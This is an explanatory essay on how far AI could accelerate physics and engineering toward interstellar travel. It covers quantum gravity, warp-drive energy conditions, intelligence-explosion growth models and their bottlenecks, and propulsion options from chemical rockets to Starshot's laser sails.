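Theory A: (E/E_P)² × [1 + (E/E_P)²]

Theory B: (E/E_P)² × [1 − (E/E_P)²]

At the Planck energy, theory A predicts a strength of 2 and theory B predicts 0. At the LHC's energy, (E/E_P)² is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁰, so the predictions differ by about 2.5 parts in 10³⁰, and gravity between colliding protons is far too weak to detect. The theories fit all the data equally well, and they are equally simple because they differ by one sign. A perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would have to give them equal probability.

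Physicists have several candidate theories of quantum gravity. In string theory, particles are tiny vibrating strings, while in loop quantum gravity, space comes in indivisible grains. A superintelligence might prove that one of these theories contradicts itself, or that only one consistent theory exists, which would settle the question without a collider. Some string theorists have hoped that only one consistent theory exists. But string theory seems to allow an enormous number of possible universes, often put at 10^500, so we would still need measurements to work out which one we live in.

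### The empty cell

Shalyt and colleagues ask whether AI could do what Einstein did. They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories: new solutions or capabilities, such as the transistor; new equations or laws, such as Kepler's; and new mathematical frameworks or guiding principles, such as calculus or field theory. Their table lists AI examples for the first two, including protein-structure prediction and a formula for how concentrated dark matter is, but has a question mark for the third.

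General relativity belongs in the third category, where physicists develop theories largely from principles and the need for consistency. Better reasoning could probably replace the most experiments in this category because of that reliance, but AI has achieved nothing in it so far.

Shalyt and colleagues also think AI for physics has been moving in the wrong direction. Astronomers first predicted eclipses from repeating cycles, then found laws, and then found principles that explained the laws. Early AI programs such as BACON produced explicit equations, but the best-known recent ones, such as the protein model AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, make excellent predictions without them. Shalyt and colleagues compare these models to the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose gears could predict eclipses although its makers had no theory of gravity.

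They add several caveats. The trend reflects what developers and funders have rewarded, not a law about AI. The historical account is also simplified, since Kepler thought he had found physical principles, and Maxwell reached his equations using imaginary mechanical vortices that he later dropped. In some fields, such as protein folding, there may be no simple law to find, and accurate prediction may be the best anyone can do.

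The trend may already be weakening. The paper's own examples of AI finding new formulas include the gluon work of 2026, which came years after AlphaFold.

Shalyt and colleagues think that coming up with new ideas is easy, even for AI, and that the hard part is judging which one is worth years of effort. Top physicists make that judgment partly by instinct and rarely write down how, so models have little to learn it from.

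There may also be no simple, testable theory left to find. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that could help separate a weakness of AI from a difficulty in physics. Researchers would train a system only on material from before 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. This would be an excellent test of reasoning, but it is easier than it sounds, because by 1911 Einstein had published the equivalence principle and astronomers had published the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century. Passing would show that a system can do a lot with the right evidence, but physicists may not have the right evidence for quantum gravity.

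### Getting more from observation

AI could help first with data that people have already collected. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit from published work for 56 years before Einstein explained it. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and his colleagues announced the first fast radio burst, a flash of radio waves from far outside our galaxy that lasted a few thousandths of a second, in data a telescope had recorded in 2001. Some well-known discrepancies are still unexplained. For example, the universe seems to be expanding about 8% faster when astronomers measure the rate from nearby galaxies than when they calculate it from the afterglow of the Big Bang.

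Archives have gaps, however. Bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second in the LHC's largest detectors, and physicists keep only a few thousand of those events per second, mostly of kinds they decided in advance were interesting. Current models may also miss anomalies in the recorded data. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models working on simulated discoveries could extend known results but consistently failed to detect anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis.

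A good reasoner could also choose better experiments by finding places where the surviving theories disagree by a measurable amount. In some models of quantum gravity, high-energy light travels slightly slower than other light. For a gamma ray of 31 GeV, the difference is only about three parts in 10¹⁸, but over seven billion years it adds up to more than half a second. NASA's Fermi telescope detected such a ray from an exploding star system in 2009, and a Chinese observatory recorded a much brighter burst in 2022. Neither showed the expected delay, which ruled out the simplest of these models without an experiment at the Planck energy.

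Some useful instruments might be fairly cheap. In 2017 two groups proposed testing whether gravity can entangle two microscopic objects, such as diamonds with a mass of about 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms. If it can, gravity is very probably quantum in some way. The experiment would fit in a laboratory, although nobody can yet control such heavy objects delicately enough. It would not distinguish theory A from theory B, because both are quantum theories.

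Searching for new principles is the most speculative route. Shalyt and colleagues suggest giving AI systems a "theory-building sandbox". A system would adopt a symmetry or some other principle as a temporary axiom, derive its consequences with algebra software, and drop it if they contradict each other or the known data. This would give physics something like the quick rejection that has helped AI so much in mathematics. It could eliminate millions of bad theories, but might still leave several that are consistent and fit the known data.

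### Warp drives

New physics would be most useful for starflight if it allowed travel faster than light. Nothing can overtake a light beam beside it, but general relativity puts no such limit on how fast space itself can stretch. In 1994 the Mexican physicist Miguel Alcubierre used this to describe a warp drive, a bubble that contracts space in front of a ship and expands it behind. He started with the shape of spacetime he wanted and used Einstein's equations to calculate what matter would produce it.

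The answer was matter with negative energy. It would violate the null energy condition, which for most kinds of matter means that energy density plus pressure in any direction is never below zero. *Quantum-gravity-inspired Alcubierre warp-drive geometries* (2026) gives a peak negative energy density of 3.7 × 10³⁷ joules per cubic metre for one version of the bubble, with a characteristic size of 100 metres and moving at the speed of light. By E = mc², that corresponds to a negative mass per cubic metre almost half as large as the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres.

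Negative energy has some theoretical basis. As *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) points out, quantum field theory also violates the null energy condition. The standard calculation for two metal plates one micrometre apart gives an energy density of about −0.0004 joules per cubic metre between them. Physicists have measured the force that pulls such plates together, but not the negative energy itself. The bubble would need nearly 10⁴¹ times as much negative energy per cubic metre, and nobody has observed anything close to that.

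*General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes* (Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron, 2026) describes other problems identified in earlier work. A crew could not create or control a faster-than-light bubble on demand, and quantum radiation would probably build up at its edge and destroy it. The paper mainly criticises recent claims that a warp drive could use only positive energy. Some of these claims relied on calculations for one set of observers, although the energy must be positive for every observer. *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (2026) summarises a proof by Jessica Santiago, Sebastian Schuster and Matt Visser that a broad family of warp drives, including Alcubierre's, violates the usual energy conditions.

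The more modest designs are slower than light. Jared Fuchs and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have found one that needs only ordinary matter, but Barzegar and colleagues say that it doesn't solve Einstein's equations. Idrissov (2026), in *Exact radial stability threshold for a Minkowski-Schwarzschild thin shell*, accepts the claim and analyses the simplest design of this kind, a hollow shell with flat space inside. The shell needs no exotic matter, but it only coasts at a constant speed, and other researchers have found that ripples in such a shell grow until it fails.

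Its benefits are also small. By Idrissov's formula, a shell ten metres in radius with the mass of 90 Earths would slow the clocks inside by about 4%. The shell would still need propulsion. In *Radiative steering of warp shells* (2026), a similar shell acts as a very heavy rocket, changing course by giving off more light on one side than the other.

A capable AI could probably resolve the dispute over the 2024 design quickly, because the dispute is about whether some equations hold. It could also search through far more spacetimes than people have. But it could not establish by calculation that large amounts of negative energy exist. A better theory might just as easily show that they can't exist, much as relativity introduced a speed limit that Newton's physics did not have.

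## How much faster could AI make science and engineering as a whole?

The debate about warp drives is unusual because it is almost entirely about what physics allows. Most projects in science and engineering involve thinking, building, testing and waiting, and AI will not speed up all of these equally.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the most detailed argument for an enormous overall speed-up. They think AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. This period would start soon after AI systems can collectively match all human researchers, which in 2025 they expected to happen within two decades. To show how strange this would be, they imagine the last century compressed into a decade, with the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925 and astronauts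 walking on the Moon in mid-1929.

### Twenty-five times more every year

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort, measured by the number of remote human researchers who could do the same work, grows at least 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power companies have for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so each year they can run 25 times as many copies. Once AI effort has caught up with human effort, total research effort grows roughly as fast as AI effort.

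They don't assume that this pace will last. They expect the largest training runs to grow about 10,000-fold more before electrical power becomes a limit, and chip production or a shortage of data could also stop this growth. In their conservative scenario, training runs have already stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI does not speed up its own development. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In their aggressive scenario, research effort keeps growing 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold over the decade.

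The calculation treats copies of an AI model as researchers, which is doubtful. Its tenfold fall in cost is based mainly on the price of reaching a given score on a test of general knowledge, which fell 500-fold in under three years, but cheaper test answers may not make scientific research cheaper. The calculation also ignores any benefit from models becoming cleverer, so its result could instead be too low.

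### Ideas take more and more researchers

A thousand times as many researchers would not make progress a thousand times as fast. Economists often describe the relationship with an idea production function:

Ȧ/A = α R^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology and Ȧ is the rate at which it rises, so Ȧ/A is its proportional growth rate. R is research effort, and α is a constant that sets how productive research is overall. The exponent λ measures how much researchers get in each other's way, for example by duplicating work. If λ is 1, they don't. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances.

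MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With this value of λ, 100 times the effort makes progress about 32 times as fast (100^0.75) at any given level of technology.

Both values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. In everything they looked at, the number of researchers was rising substantially while their productivity fell sharply. For example, chip makers have kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip at regular intervals, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

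This weakens the case for AI researchers, because much of the extra effort only keeps progress from slowing down. With the values above, each time the level of technology doubles, researchers must put in about nine times as much effort to keep it growing at the same rate (2^(2.4/0.75) ≈ 9).

But the same finding explains why fitting a century of progress into a decade would need AI researchers. At 4% growth a year, the number of researchers rises about 50-fold over a century. Making progress ten times as fast throughout would take another 21.5 times as many, since 21.5^0.75 = 10, for a total increase of about 1,100-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse get about 620 with a rougher approximation and use 1,000 in their final argument. The world has roughly ten million researchers, so a thousandfold increase would take ten billion people, more than are alive. A ten-million-fold increase in AI effort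 would be far more than enough, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would produce over 300 years' worth of progress in the decade.

The result depends a lot on λ. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it might be closer to 1 for AI than for humans. Part of the crowding effect among humans seems to arise because the most able people become researchers first, whereas all copies of a model are equally able. But the copies may also have the same ideas. In Bisht and colleagues' test, ten of one model's hypotheses about a materials paper amounted to only 2.9 distinct ideas. Since 10^0.46 is about 2.9, this crudely suggests a λ of about 0.46. If λ were 0.5, a tenfold speed-up would take 100 times the initial effort instead of 21.5 times.

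### The slowest step

The production function treats all research effort as interchangeable, but anyone running a project has to deal with particular steps. The time it takes depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. If AI speeds up some of those steps, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster those steps become. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With s = 1,000, the project as a whole goes about 2.5 times as fast if p is 0.6, and 9.9 times as fast if p is 0.9. Making s larger hardly helps, because S can never exceed 1/(1 − p). A tenfold gain is therefore possible only if the slow steps make up no more than a tenth of the critical path.

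The first satellite shows how demanding this is. Fifty-four years passed between Tsiolkovsky's paper and Sputnik. Even if thinking had taken up 60% of that time and a machine had done it a thousand times faster, Sputnik would still have taken almost 22 years. To launch it in 1908, engineers would have had to fit all the casting, fuelling, failed tests and fundraising into about five years.

This is Kelly's complaint about thinkism in numbers. But if the slow 40% of a project went four times as fast and the rest went a thousand times as fast, the whole project would go about ten times as fast. A good reply to Kelly therefore has to show that AI can make experiments and construction about four times faster, which sounds much less absurd than making them a thousand times faster.

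### Can AI speed up the slow steps?

One way to speed up research is to run experiments in parallel, which can save a lot of time but requires many more experiments and can't take less time than a single one. Suppose a chemist needs to find the temperature at which a material changes structure, to within one part in 1,000 of a range, and each furnace run takes six weeks. With one furnace, the chemist can halve the range with each run and finish after ten runs, or 60 weeks. With 31 furnaces set to evenly spaced temperatures, each round cuts the range to 1/32 of its size, so two rounds are enough (32² = 1,024). The search then takes 12 weeks but uses 62 runs. With 1,023 furnaces, it takes one round, or six weeks.

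Choosing experiments more carefully can reduce the number needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the best ones and analysing the results. In medicine, choosing a more effective drug to test also makes the trial quicker, because it needs fewer patients. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the drug's effect relative to the ordinary variation between patients, so a drug with twice the effect can be tested on about a quarter as many patients. The trial still has to last long enough for the effect, and any slow side effects, to appear.

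Simulation can replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this could work in biochemistry, materials science and robotics. So far, simulation has worked well for NASA's antennas and badly for A-Lab's compounds.

Robots could do the remaining physical work. Automated laboratories already do some of it, and robots that built more robots could expand the whole industrial base. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a $100,000 robot that replaces a worker on $50,000 a year and works five times the hours. Even with $25,000 a year in running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months. They see plenty of room for growth, because people use energy equal to only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But the payback estimate depends on the robot being as capable as the worker, and in 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person's.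 New power plants and high-tech factories also take one to three years to build, and even Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was built unusually quickly, took ten months.

Their other reply is that the slowest fields don't hold back the average. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century of it. This argument is reasonable for counting ideas. It is weaker for the economy, as they partly concede, because a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy. Farming once employed a large share of American workers and now produces less than 1% of American GDP. The argument fails for a starship, because every essential part has to work, and a century's progress in guidance software would not make up for an engine that melts.

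### When thinking cannot replace a laboratory

These arguments all come down to how well extra thinking can substitute for a shortage of physical things. MacAskill and Moorhouse model this in a footnote by splitting research effort into cognitive work, C, and physical labour and equipment, P:

R = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If P stays the same, cognitive effort has to jump by a further factor of 3.7 at the start to give the same speed-up, and then grow 43% faster. They allow for an extra factor of ten to be safe, which hardly affects their conclusion because they project a ten-million-fold increase.

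The equation has a very optimistic feature, though. Research effort can rise without limit while nobody buys another test tube. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by an elasticity of substitution, σ, and the equation assumes that σ is 1. A more general version is

R = (0.7 C^ρ + 0.3 P^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Starting with C and P both equal to 1, a ten million-fold increase in C with no change in P gives these results:

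| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 80,000-fold |
| 0.8 | about 105-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold |
| 0.25 | 1.5-fold |

At σ = 0.5, this is the same as the bottleneck formula with p = 0.7. A modest change in σ, whose value is uncertain, therefore makes the difference between a century of progress in a decade and a fairly ordinary improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse's confidence depends heavily on σ being close to 1 or on P growing very quickly.

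MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge part of this problem in another footnote, which credits the economist Philip Trammell. A growing AI workforce might first do the tasks that can run in parallel, until almost all the remaining work is experiments that must be done one after another. In one version of this model, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. They say the case then "no longer seems clear".

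Nobody has a good estimate of σ for science as a whole. Even in AI research, where it should be easier to measure, the evidence conflicts. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to test whether researchers can substitute for the computing power used in experiments. One version of their model suggested that they can, but another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, suggested that companies need both.

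### Marginal returns and normal technology

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei makes the optimistic case in more everyday terms. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or one more acre, and he suggests asking how much more we would gain from extra intelligence, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". Extra intelligence may not help when something else is missing, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. He lists five things that can limit the returns: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

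Amodei nevertheless expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. On this point he is bolder than MacAskill and Moorhouse, who give drug development as an example of a field that would speed up less. He reasons that a small number of discoveries account for much of the progress in biology and that the same few scientists often make them, which suggests that skill matters a great deal. He also points out that biologists knew about CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

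The CRISPR example only partly supports Amodei. In 2005, biologists matched the DNA between CRISPR's repeats to known viral sequences and worked out that CRISPR was probably a defence against viruses. Databases contained far fewer viral sequences in 1987. A brilliant biologist might have made the discovery a decade sooner, but would still have had to wait for other people to sequence more viruses. Amodei accepts that such waits for data will slow AI at first, but expects AI to find ways around them over time.

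The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a much more cautious view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products, and argue that people and institutions limit the speed of the last two, however fast the methods advance. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working practices around them, which took about forty years.

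Economic surveys so far are consistent with slow adoption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But the argument from slow adoption applies better to the economy than to discovery. A small laboratory can change how it works in a month, and a new theorem is a discovery even if nobody has used it yet. A large engineering programme is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, because it involves suppliers, regulators and governments that can't change quickly.

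### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

Software should be one of the easiest kinds of engineering to speed up, because nothing physical has to be made. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

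With autocomplete and two generations of AI agents, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many batches of changes and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. The bottleneck formula gives the same 1.3-fold increase in releases if writing code was originally about a quarter of the work. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, checking the code and preparing it for users.

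Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of AI tools and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25. If physical science worked the same way, which nobody has shown, it would be in the bottom row of the table above. The researchers also found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased.

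The study was not a randomised experiment, although the two groups showed no sign of different trends before one adopted AI. It can't measure software quality directly, and it leaves out programs that companies write for themselves. The number of lines is also a poor measure of progress, because AI tools can write more code than necessary. Releases, which rose by 30%, are closer to what this field should count as innovation. The gap between code and releases may narrow as agents get better at reviewing each other's work.

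AI companies have reported bigger effects on their own work. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that they had become about four times as productive. Yet Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its own rate of progress. These findings are compatible, because if AI makes engineers four times as productive at tasks that take up to two-thirds of the critical path, overall progress is at most twice as fast.

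Even in AI research, the remaining time probably includes a lot of waiting for experiments. About 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### Could AI research speed itself up?

A small speed-up could still lead to a large one through Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026, distinguishes two ways this can happen. AI can become capable of a larger share of research tasks, or it can do more of the tasks it already handles with the same computing power. The second is like adding researchers, but it doesn't help with tasks that still need a person.

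Feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which engineers have long used to design better chips. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback has to be. Progress keeps accelerating, with no additional people or computing power, if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

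Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. They put the first at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models. The second therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

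The strength of the loop is then 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.585, or about 0.6. Because this is below 1, an initial boost fades instead of building on itself. The feedback would still eventually make algorithms improve about 2.4 times as fast as they would without it (1/(1 − 0.585)).

The estimate is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation where two of the economists work, they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

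*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more dramatic answer, using a different model that adds a second feedback loop in which a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. Growth can't become infinite, so the result is best read as very fast growth until something outside the model stops it. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Whether AI would do so is the main point in dispute, since testing a rocket engine is much harder to automate than writing its control software.

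Even a self-sustaining loop might do little to speed up most of engineering. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The loop needs only the narrow abilities, which may include much of mathematics and coding because a computer can check the results. The loop could also stall after a burst of progress. For example, if a piece of software already runs at half its maximum possible speed, further improvements can at most double its speed.

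## What would interstellar travel require, and which parts could AI improve?

Interstellar travel has physical limits that no amount of research can change, and the most obvious comes from distance. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is about 4.4 light years away, so a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 44 years to get there. Voyager 1, which left Earth in 1977 and moves at about 17 kilometres per second, would take about 77,000 years to go that far.

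Without a warp drive, the trip would take at least 4.4 years, and many interesting planets are much further away. *Interstellar Travel May Soon Be Within Reach* (McInnes, 2026) gives the example of LHS 1140b, a rocky planet 48 light years away with a recently confirmed atmosphere. Getting there at a tenth of light speed would take 480 years.

### The rocket equation

A rocket pushes itself forward by throwing propellant backwards. It also has to accelerate the propellant it hasn't used yet, so the mass it needs rises very steeply with its target speed. Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper contained the basic equation:

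Δv = v_e ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the change in the ship's speed, v_e is the exhaust velocity (the speed at which the rocket expels its propellant), m₀ is the mass with full tanks, m₁ is the mass with empty tanks and ln is the natural logarithm. For a ship that starts from rest and gets close to the speed of light, c, the equation becomes

Δv/c = tanh[(v_e/c) ln(m₀/m₁)]

The function tanh never reaches 1, so the ship never reaches light speed. At a tenth of light speed (0.1c), the two versions give nearly the same answer.

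The best chemical rockets in use have an exhaust velocity of about 4.5 km/s. To reach 0.1c, such a rocket would need a ratio of fueled to empty mass of about e^6,700, or 10^2,900. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Better chemistry would barely help, because chemical bonds don't store enough energy. A 1960s test engine that burned a hard-to-handle combination of lithium, fluorine and hydrogen reached about 5.3 km/s, and even that would require a mass ratio of about e^5,700.

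Stopping at the destination takes as large a change in speed as starting, so a ship that brakes with its own engine needs the square of the mass ratio required to reach cruising speed.

| Propulsion | Exhaust velocity | Mass ratio to reach 0.1c | Mass ratio to reach 0.1c and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 4.5 km/s | 10^2,900 | 10^5,800 |
| Hydrogen heated by a reactor | 9 km/s | 10^1,450 | 10^2,900 |
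| Fission fragments, ideal | 0.04c | 12 | 150 |
| Fusion, Project Daedalus design | 0.033c | 20 | 400 |
| Fusion, ideal | 0.09c | 3 | 10 |
| Antimatter, rough estimate | 0.3c | 1.4 | 2 |

### The energy that no design can avoid

Even a perfect engine has to supply the ship's energy of motion, which is

E = (γ − 1)mc², with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

where m is the ship's mass and v is its speed. For a 1,000-tonne ship at 0.1c, this comes to about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules. The whole world uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so launching one ship would take at least three-quarters of a year's energy for everyone on Earth. A thousand tonnes is not extravagant either, at a little over twice the mass of the International Space Station.

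A one-gram probe needs only about 1.9 × 10¹² joules to reach 0.2c, roughly the energy in 54,000 litres of petrol. Engineers can't change the energy each kilogram needs to reach a given speed, but they can choose the probe's mass and speed. Making the payload lighter is therefore one of the most useful things better design could do.

### Fission, fusion and antimatter

Fission splits heavy atoms such as uranium and turns a little under 0.1% of their mass into energy. The simplest fission rocket uses a reactor to heat hydrogen and blow it out of a nozzle. American engineers ran these engines on the ground in the 1960s, but their exhaust is only about twice as fast as a chemical rocket's, because it can't be hotter than the reactor can survive. A better idea is to let the fragments of the split atoms fly out directly, at about 4% of light speed. The fuel would have to be extremely thin, because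 solid fuel stops its own fragments within a few micrometres. Nobody has built such an engine.

A ship could also propel itself by setting off nuclear bombs behind a thick plate. In 1968 the physicist Freeman Dyson described a 400,000-tonne version that would use 300,000 bombs to reach about 3.3% of light speed and arrive at Alpha Centauri in about 130 years. Engineers probably understand this method better than any other way of moving a large ship between stars. But a 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, and the ship would have to carry many more bombs to be able to stop.

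Fusion joins light atoms and releases about four times as much energy per kilogram as fission. The classic design is Project Daedalus, which members of the British Interplanetary Society worked on from 1973 to 1978. Their ship would have weighed about 54,000 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel, and would have carried 450 tonnes of instruments past another star at 12% of light speed without slowing down. Its engine would have ignited 250 small fuel pellets every second. The National Ignition Facility in California fires its lasers about once a day, and it did not get more energy out of a fusion pellet than the lasers delivered to it until December 2022. The ship would also have needed huge amounts of helium-3, which is so rare on Earth that the designers planned to collect it from Jupiter's atmosphere.

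Antimatter turns all its mass into energy when it meets ordinary matter. About 2.5 tonnes of it, combined with the same amount of matter, would supply the 1,000-tonne ship's kinetic energy at 0.1c if none were wasted. Most of the useful energy comes out as fast charged particles, which a magnetic nozzle could direct backwards. Stopping at the destination would take more antimatter. But physicists have made only about 20 billionths of a gram in total, and making it takes vastly more energy than it gives back. It also has to be stored without touching its container. A superintelligence might find a much more efficient way to make antimatter, but the process would still take at least as much energy as the antimatter could later release.

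### Leaving the engine at home

A light sail is a thin reflective craft pushed by light, so it avoids the rocket equation and doesn't have to carry its energy source. According to *Interstellar Travel IV* (Williams, 2026), sails are currently the most plausible way to reach another star within a human lifetime. Sunlight can push a sail, but its intensity falls with the square of the distance from the Sun, so the fastest designs use lasers.

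Light that bounces straight back off a perfect mirror exerts a force of 2P/c, where P is the power of the beam and c is the speed of light. A 100-gigawatt beam pushes with about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult. That force would barely accelerate a ship, but it can accelerate a two-gram craft at more than 30,000 times Earth's gravity.

This is the idea behind Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016 with a pledge of $100 million. James Benford, who led its sail team, describes the design in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (Benford, 2026). A mothership in space would release sails about five metres wide and less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, with the instruments built into them. On the ground, 100 million small lasers would combine their light into a 100-gigawatt beam that would accelerate each sail to about 0.2c in about ten minutes.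 The sail would fly past Alpha Centauri about 22 years later, take pictures and measurements, and send home about 100 kilobytes of data.

A Starshot probe would have no way to slow down. At 0.2c, it would cross the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 42 minutes and pass a planet the size of Earth in about a fifth of a second. A second laser at the destination could slow it down, but someone would have to build the laser there first. In 1984, the physicist Robert Forward proposed that a large sail could drop its outer ring, which would reflect laser light from home onto the front of the inner part and slow it. His scheme needed a lens 1,000 kilometres wide to keep the beam focused. A magnetic sail, which is a loop of superconducting wire, could brake against the thin gas between the stars without using fuel, but braking would take years and the sail would be far too heavy for a probe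 of a few grams.

Sails also waste a lot of energy, because light that bounces off a slow mirror keeps most of its energy. Even a perfect sail that reaches 0.1c converts less than 10% of the light energy that hits it into kinetic energy. Pushing the 1,000-tonne ship to that speed would take at least 4.7 × 10²¹ joules of light, or about eight years of world energy use.

### What happened to Starshot

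Starshot is not being built. Its executive director, Pete Worden, said in Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* that the organisers had put it on hold and were trying to hand parts of it to others. Most of the $100 million seems never to have arrived. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose plan inspired the project, said his group received less than $200,000 over eight years.

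In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, Benford (2026) objects to the article's tone. He says the project paused in 2024 after completing its first phase, which was to look for problems that would make the idea impossible. He estimates that this phase cost $25 million. Benford has an obvious interest in whether the project is judged a success, but the two accounts agree on most of the engineering. The teams found nothing that ruled the plan out, but they developed most of their solutions only to the concept stage, which Benford puts at level 2 on the nine-level scale engineers use to rate a technology's readiness.

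The laser array is the furthest from existing technology. Benford says its size and power are about 100,000 times beyond the state of the art. The light waves from all 100 million lasers have to stay in step, but researchers have managed this with only tens of lasers in a laboratory. The array also has to make millions of adjustments every second to correct for turbulence in the air.

It would also cost too much. Kelvin Long, an engineer who worked on the project, told Scientific American that laser power costs about $100 per watt and that the price has to fall to between one and five cents. At the current price, 100 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion. Long thought a launch might be possible in 30 or 40 years.

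### A sail designed by a neural network

AI has already helped with the sail. A Starshot sail has to weigh almost nothing and reflect a lot of light over a range of wavelengths, because the Doppler effect stretches the laser light it receives as it speeds up. Light that leaves Earth at 1,550 nanometres reaches a sail moving at 0.2c at about 1,900 nanometres.

One way to meet these demands is to punch a regular pattern of tiny holes in a sheet of silicon nitride, a strong and very transparent material. The holes reduce the sheet's mass and, if they have the right size and spacing, make it reflect much more light. Finding a good pattern by hand is difficult because so many are possible.

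Norder, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Pentagonal photonic crystal mirrors*, used neural topology optimisation. A neural network proposes a pattern, and a physics simulator calculates how much light the pattern reflects at each wavelength. From this, the program calculates how far the sail would travel before reaching its final speed, adjusts the network to shorten that distance, and repeats. The network needs no database of earlier designs because it learns only from the simulator.

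The program first produced familiar square and hexagonal patterns, with details too fine to make cheaply. The researchers then required the sheet to keep more of its material, and got an unusual pentagonal pattern with holes of several shapes. It reflects less light at its best wavelength than the ordinary patterns do, but it works over a wider range of wavelengths. When the researchers asked for the shortest launch time instead of the shortest distance, a hexagonal pattern did about as well, so the pentagonal pattern was not essential.

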